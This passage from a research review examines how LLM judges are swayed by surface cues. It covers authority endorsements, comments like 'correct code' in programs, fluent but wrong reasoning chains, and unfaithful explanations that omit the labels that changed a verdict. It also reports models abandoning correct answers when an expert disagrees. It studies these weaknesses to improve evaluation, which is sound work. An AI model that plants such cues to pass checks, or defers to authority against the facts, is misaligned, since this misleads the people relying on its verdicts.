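In ordinary speech, "wait" after a statement signals doubt about it, so a judge could read the inserted phrase as doubt about the first answer. The experiment has no control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. It is good evidence that a few words between the answers can change a verdict, but only weak evidence that they do so by imitating reasoning.

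### Endorsements by rank

If judges treat an endorsement as testimony, its effect should depend on who gives it. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested this in *Who Endorsed It?* with four ranks of endorser in each of three fields. In medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. They added one line after each multiple-choice question stating that such a person thinks the answer is X, and X was correct in half of the endorsed prompts. The 11 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, answered the questions themselves rather than grading answers, so the results bear on judges only indirectly.

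This is the change in accuracy, in points, when the endorsed answer was wrong, for five of the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Model | Accuracy with no endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B, built on Qwen3) | 54.3% | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 25.7% | +22.0 | +14.1 | +9.9 | −17.4 |
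| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 27.7% | −7.4 | −11.7 | −18.1 | −18.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.3% | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.3% | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |

Endorsing a wrong answer did more harm the higher the endorser's rank, for all five models. Two models became much more accurate when a student endorsed a wrong answer, which the student's opinion cannot sensibly explain. Any extra line after the question may have made these models more likely to produce a usable answer. If so, their baseline is unreliable, and the fair comparison is between ranks. Accuracy fell by 39 points for Qwen3 4B, 34 for DeepSeek-R1, 25 for Gemma 2, 24 for Qwen2.5 and 11 for Olmo when the endorser was a physician instead of a first-year student.

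Endorsements of the right answer worked the same way. A physician's endorsement raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 38 points. A first-year student's endorsement counted against the answer, lowering DeepSeek-R1's score by 13 points and the two Gemma models' scores by 8 and 9.

The method Mammen and colleagues used can't support their conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others "despite their chain-of-thought capabilities". To keep the test deterministic, they read the probabilities of the option letters directly instead of having the models write anything, so the reasoning models never reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.6% on algebra problems with five options, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The study does test whether the weight changes from reasoning training reduce deference even when a model doesn't think before answering, and one matched pair suggests that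 they don't. On a second medical set, a physician's wrong endorsement lowered the score of Olmo 3.1 32B by 26 points and that of its Think version by 28.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar ranking when models acted as judges. They most favored answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by a human, a language model, and an unknown source. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label (see the section on explanations).

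### Comments that credit an expert

Code offers a cleaner test, because a program either solves the problem or fails, and comments don't change what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each. They removed all comments from the programs and asked judges to reason briefly, then mark each program correct or incorrect. They repeated the test with a comment at the top, drawn from ten templates that credit the program to either an expert or a beginner. In a third version, the comment contained only the words "correct code".

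The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of programs that a judge passed, averaged over the five languages. The first number in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for wrong ones, where a rise means more false acceptances.

| Judge | Expert comment | Beginner comment | "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.3 / +2.1 | −5.2 / −6.3 | +6.3 / +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.6 / +0.9 | −14.3 / −5.2 | +11.1 / +8.0 |
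| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 / −1.1 | −1.5 / −0.8 | +26.8 / +22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.0 / +0.1 | −4.1 / −4.0 | +33.2 / +24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 / −0.2 | −12.4 / −6.2 | +16.2 / +16.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.2 / +0.3 | −3.0 / −4.0 | +8.4 / +9.9 |

The expert comment had almost no effect at any model size, although its templates both name an expert and promise that the code is right. The beginner comment had a larger effect, which matches Mammen and colleagues' finding that some models judged an answer less favorably when a student supported it. But the beginner templates also warn that the code may be faulty, so the effect of the author is mixed with that of the warning. The words "correct code" had the largest effect by far. A judge may discount an author's boast but treat a bare label as part of the task's data, though the study didn't test this.

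Moon and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't bring robustness, but the expert comment had little effect for scale to reduce. Their strongest evidence comes from a comment that misdescribes what the program does. By their measure, the average shift in accuracy, it moved GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini (20.8 points against 16.1) and Llama 70B more than Llama 8B (19.1 against 11.7). Differences in starting accuracy again distort the comparison. Llama 8B passed only 21% of correct programs without a comment, so it had few right verdicts to lose. When the net loss is measured as a share of the correct programs each judge had passed without the comment, the larger model is more robust in both families, losing 28% for GPT-4o against 59% for GPT-4o-mini, and 52% for Llama 70B against 78% for Llama 8B.

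Two models specialized for code look like an exception. On Python programs, the expert comment raised false acceptances by 13 points for CodeLlama 34B and 5 points for CodeLlama 7B. But the 7B model already accepted 89% of wrong programs without the comment, so it had little room to get worse.

### Judges released in 2026

The judges discussed so far all date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of majority endorsement on the seven judges from their answer-order test, five of which date from 2026. They counted a judge as biased if the cue reliably changed more than 5 verdicts per 100 beyond the rerun baseline. None of the five newer judges met this criterion. One of the two older judges did, with 15 extra changes per 100. The other six judges had between 1 and 6.

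Compared with V3's 45-point loss on Emerton, this result suggests that the weakness has nearly gone. But the weakness may never have been general, since GPT-4o already resisted the majority cue fairly well in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different pairs.

The authority cue has lasted longer. It biased three of the five newer judges and both older ones. When Lukassen and colleagues also put it on the better answer, it biased all five newer judges. Those five and one older judge each changed between 14 and 35 verdicts per 100. A judge that trusted the authority would have no reason to abandon the better answer, so many of the judges were probably marking the endorsed answer down, unless they had often preferred the worse answer at the start. This would explain why a false authority improved accuracy on Emerton. A single "authority bias" score therefore combines two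 opposite reactions, deference and suspicion. Claude Opus 4.6 showed deference, or something like it, when Yin and colleagues' invented citations led it to the wrong answer in a fifth of pairs.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives the most direct figures on how recent models respond to experts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, learned that an expert disagreed, and could then change their answers. Here too, the models revised their own answers rather than judging someone else's.

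| Model | Trials | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right to wrong, share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,986 | 292 | 73 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,984 | 395 | 76 | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,987 | 182 | 46 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 250 | 28 | 6 | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 226 | 9 | 3 | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 249 | 3 | 4 | 1.2% |

For the first four models, 80% to 84% of the changes were harmful. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives way to the expert at random would produce the same figure, so it isn't evidence that the expert misled them selectively. The models differed in how often they gave way, from 24% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4 to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave way less than half as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

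Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra had a rate of harmful changes only 3.5 points below that of GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be chance on 250 trials. A 2026 release date therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep a correct answer when an expert disagrees, although Claude Opus 4.8 almost always did.

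## Tests with wrong answers that come with plausible reasoning

A wrong answer with its own derivation is harder for a judge to handle than an endorsement, which sits outside the answer and can be ignored without understanding the question. The judge has to find the error in the derivation, and it can mistake fluent steps for checked ones. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that this is hard in proofs because, after one false claim, every later step can still follow correctly from the step before it, leaving no surface sign that the argument has failed. Passing such an answer counts as a judging error, even if the fluent text caused it.

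### One bad step

Suppose a judge has to grade this proof that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n:

1. 12 divides n², so 3 and 4 both divide n².
2. 3 divides n², so 3 divides n.
3. 4 divides n², so 4 divides n.
4. 3 and 4 both divide n and have no common factor, so 12 divides n.

The claim is false because 12 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. The error is in step 3. Step 2 relies on the rule that if a prime, such as 3, divides n², it also divides n. The rule does not cover step 3 because 4 is not prime.

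Step 3 has the same wording as step 2, and step 4 follows validly from steps 2 and 3. A judge that only checks whether each line sounds like it follows from the last will pass the proof. To catch the error, the judge must name the rule behind each step and check that the rule's conditions hold, or test the claim on a few small numbers.

The logic of step 4 is sound, but its conclusion is false because it relies on an earlier error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls such steps accumulation errors. The models it tested were accurate on correct steps, worse on steps with their own errors, and much worse on steps that inherited an error.

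A judge can lower its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, simply by passing less of everything. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates skill from strictness:

d′ = z(share of right answers passed) − z(share of wrong answers passed),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. One that passes 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28, and so does one that passes 98% and 78%. The second judge is more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart. The studies below do not report d′, but their published rates are enough to calculate it.

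### Planted errors in 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from before reasoning-trained judges. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts, then inserted 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong date, a missing fact or a miscalculation, into the answers. Students checked the edits, leaving 1,884 answers with errors and 516 harmless rewrites. The table gives the percentage of errors that left a judge's score unchanged.

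| Judge | Long-form writing | Facts | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 |
| Gemini | 61 | 73 | 54 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74 | 84 | 75 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86 | 95 | 90 | 71 |

Every judge did best on reasoning, where the errors were often visible without solving the problem. In one category, the edit changed only the final answer, which then contradicted the correct working.

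Some of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo seemed to catch may reflect unstable scoring, since its score also changed on 29% of the harmless rewrites, compared with 43% of the errors in long-form writing and 75% of those in reasoning. Adding a rubric made it miss more errors (85% in long-form writing), perhaps because the rubric had only a three-point scale. Some of the judges' explanations named an error that the score didn't reflect, but counting these as detections raised the detection rate only slightly.

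When GPT-4-Turbo also had the original answer for reference, it missed only 4% of reasoning errors. But that test is easier, because any score below full marks counts as catching the error. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed at most 5% of errors in any category, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless rewrites.

### Answers with and without the reasoning behind them

Errors that a model makes on its own are better tests of persuasion because they come with the reasoning that led to them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), reasoning models answered 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. Each judge saw the final answer alone, and then the answer with the chain of thought that produced it. Without reasoning first, the judge had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct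 and "uncertain" otherwise. A false acceptance here is a wrong answer that the judge called "certain".

What Tu and colleagues call overconfidence is the number of false acceptances divided by all answers. Dividing by the wrong answers alone gives these false-acceptance rates on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Judge | Qwen3 8B's answers, without → with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, without → with reasoning |
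|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Reading Qwen3 8B's reasoning made weak judges more likely to accept its answers and strong judges more likely to reject them. One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" is. Qwen3 8B placed the song on the wrong album, then told a plausible story about a fan, who was the wrong person. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning. Claude used such reasoning to reject wrong answers, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%.

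The distinction between weak and strong judges disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key fell from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Their d′ also fell, from 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o and from 2.6 to 0.4 for Claude, so greater leniency alone does not explain the drop. When shown the reasoning, neither could tell DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

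Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, but they did not test this. The smaller model's reasoning may also contain signs of error. On another question, it wavers between two dates, which a strong judge could take as a warning.

GLM-Z1 32B is a reasoning-trained relative of GLM-4 32B. On Qwen3 8B's answers, GLM-Z1 accepted 19% of the wrong ones when it saw the answer alone and 57% when it also saw the accompanying reasoning, compared with 61% and 83% for GLM-4. GLM-Z1 was stricter, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both judges had a d′ of 1.5 on the answer alone, and adding the reasoning lowered it to 0.9 for GLM-Z1 but only to 1.4 for GLM-4. Reasoning training did not protect GLM-Z1 from this effect in a test that required an immediate verdict.

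The results on mathematics are less consistent. The judges graded 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, all written by Qwen3 8B. Showing them the reasoning raised the false-acceptance rate from 34% to 87% for Qwen3 14B and from 1% to 9% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 70% to 54% for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was above 80% with and without the reasoning. Two of the three "strong" judges therefore accepted most wrong answers even when they saw no reasoning. Those two probably could not work out the answers without writing anything down, but that does not explain why GPT-4o did well.

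### Fluency and factual accuracy

To see what in the reasoning influences a judge, Tu and colleagues inserted four short statements of common knowledge at the start of Qwen3 8B's reasoning, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The statements were true but irrelevant, so they broke the flow. In other versions, some were false, for example that the orbit takes 100 days. The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge passed; 44.8% of all answers were right.

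| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Four true statements | One of the four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Breaking the flow of the reasoning strongly affected every judge except Llama, and a false statement added little to the effect. The same four true statements did less harm at the end of the reasoning, and GPT-4o still passed 39.2%.

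The judges did not become better at finding wrong answers. GPT-4o passed only 18.4% of answers, although 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. DeepSeek rejected nearly all of them. The stray sentences acted as a surface cue that counted against an answer regardless of its quality.

The factual test is also weak because the false statements had nothing to do with the question. A judge that noticed the error about the Earth's orbit had no reason to change its verdict on an answer about a pop song. A better test would use a false step that the answer depends on. Adding more false statements did not steadily lower the pass rate. GPT-4o's rate rose to 23.4% in the version meant to have all four statements wrong, though in the wording Tu and colleagues print for that version, the statement about the oceans is true again.

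### High agreement that hides missed errors

Qwen3 8B answered 94% of Tu and colleagues' school maths problems correctly, so a judge that accepted nearly every answer would look accurate. When the same model judged the answers, showing it the reasoning raised its agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 14 models used as judges. Each model corrected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and wrote comments on the mistakes. The same models then judged every comment as valid or invalid, after analysing the student's code and comparing it with the correction. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid, mostly because they gave wrong advice.

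Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. Among 1,000 comments, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would do this:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid comment | 887 | 37 | 924 |
| Invalid comment | 57 | 19 | 76 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

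The judge agrees with the experts 90.6% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.24. A judge that passed everything would agree with them 92.4% of the time.

Such a judge also makes models look more alike than they are. If *g* is the share of a model's comments that are valid, the judge passes 0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*), or 0.75 + 0.21*g*. Claude 3 Opus had the highest share of valid comments, 95.4%, and GPT-4 had the lowest, 86.5%. The judge would pass 95.0% of Claude 3 Opus's comments and 93.2% of GPT-4's, shrinking the gap from about nine percentage points to two.

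Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning-trained model, caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d′ is 1.1, the same as the judge in the table, so it seems to have rejected more comments without being better at telling valid from invalid ones. Its overall agreement would be about 81%, so a developer choosing by agreement would pick a judge that missed far more errors.

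Combining judges helped only slightly because they missed the same comments. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid ones, and a rule that rejected a comment if at least four judges objected caught 30.9%. Jain and colleagues did better by estimating each judge's two rates from human labels, then solving for *g*. With labelled comments from five models, their estimate of *g* for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 points. This method corrects a model's average but cannot identify which comments are wrong. The study covers only one task, and most of its judges date from 2024.

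### Finding the wrong step

The best evidence on reasoning-trained judges comes from proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions and found 780 wrong. They counted any step built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so step 4 of the divisibility proof would be marked wrong along with step 3.

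The 29 models tested as judges had to mark every step, and in a separate task, name the first wrong one. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy *B*, the mean of the shares of correct and wrong steps marked rightly, and *F*, their harmonic mean. The two shares are therefore

B ± √(B(B − F)).

For GPT-4.1, *B* is 56.17 and *F* is 24.66, which gives 98% and 14%. The formula does not determine which share belongs to the correct steps. The table assigns them the higher one because Pandit and colleagues report that weak judges mark nearly every step correct. If this assumption is wrong for a balanced judge such as Gemini, d′ is still the same.

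| Judge | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps passed | d′ | First error found, share of flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 2.4 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 2.0 | 52% |
| o3 | 95% | 38% | 2.0 | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 38% | 1.9 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 1.8 | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 43% | 1.7 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 52% | 1.2 | 32% |
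| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 62% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Kimi K2 | 96% | 72% | 1.2 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 0.9 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 85% | 0.8 | 10% |

The four judges at the bottom have no reasoning training, and they passed between 72% and 90% of wrong steps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, and o3 passed fewer than half as many wrong steps as GPT-4.1. These are not matched pairs, but the difference is large.

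Model size mattered much less. Kimi K2 is many times larger than Qwen3 8B but was no better at telling right steps from wrong ones. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters passed 62%, 63% and 64% of wrong steps. DeepSeek-R1 passed fewer wrong steps than Kimi K2 but had the same d′, so it did better mostly because it was stricter. The later reasoning models from OpenAI and Google did get better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

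Even GPT-5 accepted about a fifth of the wrong steps as correct and failed to locate the first error in more than a third of flawed solutions. Some of the flawed solutions were its own, and a model may repeat an oversight when it checks its own work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader based on o3 made errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, a higher rate than for any other model's solutions.

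The form of the proof probably affects the result too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proofs in a semi-formal language, where a line names the rule that justifies it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. A bad step is easier to find when the rule is stated, although these proofs were also simpler than olympiad solutions.

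### Grading whole proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on university mathematics. Forty-eight experts graded five models' proofs of 272 problems on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven judges graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and GPT-5.2 Pro 38.0%. Given their overall pass rates, Maverick must have passed about 98% of the sound proofs, DeepSeek 88% and GPT-5.2 Pro 91%. Their d′ values, which measure how well each judge tells sound proofs from flawed ones, are therefore 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7. Maverick was much more lenient than DeepSeek but only slightly worse at telling the two apart. GPT-5.2 Pro, the only one of the three with reasoning training, had a smaller lead than *Hard2Verify* would suggest.

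The threshold may explain part of this. The experts gave many proofs 0.75 because of a subtle gap, and a judge that gave them 0.9, one grade higher, would have falsely accepted them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.13 on average.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that instructions cannot override the model's sense of rigor. But the experts had graded with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the new one should have agreed with them less. The result is consistent with the model ignoring the new rubric, but it is weak evidence about whether a better rubric could reduce false acceptances.

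### Lack of skill or deference to fluent text

Judges may pass wrong answers because they cannot find the fault or because fluent text persuades them. In the first case, better models should catch more wrong answers, and *Hard2Verify* shows that they do. In the second, a judge should accept answers that it would have rejected without the reasoning. Tu and colleagues' test can detect this because the judge has the same knowledge whether or not it sees the reasoning. Extra information should never make a judge worse at telling right from wrong, since the judge could ignore it. GPT-4o and Claude became much worse after reading DeepSeek's reasoning, which is strong evidence that they deferred to it.

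That evidence is limited because the judges had to answer at once, and they may have trusted the reasoning because they had no chance to check it. The judges in *Hard2Verify* could reason first, but Pandit and colleagues did not ask them for a verdict without the proof, so the study cannot separate the two causes. Repeating Tu and colleagues' comparison with a judge that thinks before its verdict, such as GPT-5, would settle much of the question.

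Other evidence suggests that a judge can know the right answer and still miss the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and asked for the first bad step. Llama 3.1 405B solves 96.8% of a standard set of school problems, yet such models struggled to find the step even when given the correct solution. They did much better with a corrected version of the student's own solution, especially the more capable models. The difficulty therefore seems to be in comparing two lines of argument, which is a separate skill from solving the problem. Similarly, *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* found that judges identified errors more reliably when they saw each step with only the earlier steps it depends on, so the rest of the text may distract a judge as well as persuade it.

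Direct evidence that style affects judges' scores is weaker. In *QEDBENCH*, the scores from Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose with the density of mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro's did not. The correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17, which would account for about 3% of the variation in scores, and better proofs may contain more formulas. Judges were also too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis. This could reflect uneven skill, but the solvers also did badly in combinatorics and well in complex analysis, and a judge has more room to err upwards when grading poor proofs.

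*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes cases in which both causes seem to operate. Its o3 grader gave credit to an elaborate argument about height functions without checking the required condition that the paths do not cross. It also treated false claims as mere gaps in justification. Overall, though, it gave too much credit by more than a point in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%, so it had no general bias towards approval.

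Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built two relevant tests using problems with images. The first pairs a bare correct answer with a long wrong derivation by a strong model. Every model they sampled had failed these questions, so a judge that picks the derivation may simply be unable to solve the problem. The second uses easy questions that several models consistently got right, and plants one fault in the reasoning while leaving the final answer correct. This second test, with 738 pairs, is the better one because a judge that misses the fault can probably solve the problem itself. Chen and colleagues report that weaknesses on their benchmark extend beyond small models to the GPT series, but they asked the general-purpose judges for a verdict without visible reasoning, as Tu and colleagues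 did.

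## What judges' explanations and internal activations reveal

The experiments so far used only verdicts to infer a blind spot. Researchers have also examined judges' explanations and activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the verdict. If judges' explanations were faithful, people could find surface-cue bias by reading them.

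By 2024, Ye and colleagues had already found reason to doubt judges' explanations. The judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones, but their explanations did not show the influence of being told that an answer had been refined.

### Labels that the reasons leave out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this with 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair they added two invented labels, for example that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better answer and gave a brief reason, then judged each pair again with the labels swapped.

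The table shows how many times out of 100 the judge chose the first answer, before and after the swap. The first answer starts with the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | 72 → 42 | 58 → 42 | 77 → 61 | 77 → 73 |
| Human / unknown source | 54 → 47 | 51 → 48 | 78 → 64 | 85 → 79 |
| Human / language model | 45 → 41 | 56 → 50 | 78 → 62 | 83 → 61 |
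| Language model / unknown source | 43 → 39 | 52 → 47 | 72 → 68 | 58 → 53 |
| Expert / unknown source | 62 → 44 | – | – | – |

In all of these runs, the judges' reasons cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, and never a label. On ELI5, swapping the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, so in those cases its reasons left out something that decided the outcome. But seven of the 17 shifts are five verdicts or fewer, which could be chance even if no verdict moved the other way.

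Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, but their own figures partly contradict this. When the first LitBench story was labeled "unknown", Gemini chose the second story 21 times if it was labeled "human" and 47 times if it was labeled "language model". Swapping one pair of labels cannot reveal such an effect, because it doesn't compare results across pairs.

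The prompt also limits the conclusion. It asked for the verdict before the reason, and a language model writes from left to right, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. A reasoning-trained judge works through the question before it decides, and its reasoning can refer to a cue more openly. For example, R1 cited the 90% majority in the reasoning that Qian Wang and colleagues examined.

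*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges did not mention the labels, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B often mentioned them on ELI5.

| Labels and data | Judge | Shift after swapping labels, in points | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Date, ELI5 | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
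| Date, ELI5 | Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% |
| Date, LitBench | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Education, LitBench | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Ethnicity, ELI5 | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 25% |
| Ethnicity, ELI5 | Qwen3 235B | −3 | 46% |

Gemma and Qwen were as biased about dates as GPT-4o, although they mentioned the date in about half their explanations. They also often mentioned ethnicity but favored neither group overall. A judge may mention a label only to dismiss it, so whether an explanation mentions a label is poor evidence of whether the label influenced the judge. The researchers also describe closed models as less transparent than open ones, but this contrast depends on two models and mostly on one dataset. Llama 3 70B, which is open, never mentioned the dates.

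### Reasons that change with the label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to separate reasons that come from the texts from reasons that a judge makes up to fit a cue. They kept the texts *X* fixed, changed only the labels *C*, and compared both the verdict *r* and the explanation *e*. They call a judge cue-invariant if

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*) and E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*],

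where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how much it praises detail. The first condition fails if a label changes the verdicts. The second fails if it changes the explanations. The most telling cases are those where the verdict stays the same and the explanation changes, because the new reasons cannot come from the texts. Tapwal and colleagues treat cue-invariance as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could give the same false reason every time.

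Most of their tests used two summaries of one document, written by the same model to mean the same thing. Five small open judges compared 1,000 such pairs. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers then reversed the labels, replaced them with uninformative but credible-looking badges (the placebo), or revealed the original labels after the judge had given a verdict with the reversed ones.

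| Judge | Chose summary 1, no labels | With labels | Labels reversed | Placebo | Changed verdict after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively. The judges never called a tie, though the printed prompt allows ties.

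The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but probably not by making judges favor summaries from language models, since all five judges still favored summary 1 when the labels were reversed. The paper's text is inconsistent with its own data on this point: it says that judges followed the misleading labels, but the breakdown of the shifts shows them moving the opposite way. A simpler explanation is that seeing any label pushed these judges towards the first summary, except for Qwen with the placebo. Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. It may have been reacting to being corrected.

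The evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between two explanations as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.5. For cases where a label changed but the verdict did not, they report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. That would make the explanations near opposites, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported figures may be values of that measure instead.

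Another score is 1 if an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favored label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the rest at most 0.10. All of these averages are below 0.5, so there is little sign that judges adopted the favored label's language.

The tests with edited summaries are more believable. Padding one summary moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it, and 30% to 55% of the explanations matched the cue, for example by praising detail. Explanation distances were 0.14 to 0.18. Confident wording moved a similar share of verdicts, and 48% to 67% of explanations matched the cue. Judges also praise detail in unpadded summaries, so the raw shares overstate the effect.

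Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made padding more effective, moving 9 to 14 verdicts in 100. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a list of criteria lets a judge reward the same feature several times. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

### Seven cues inside the model

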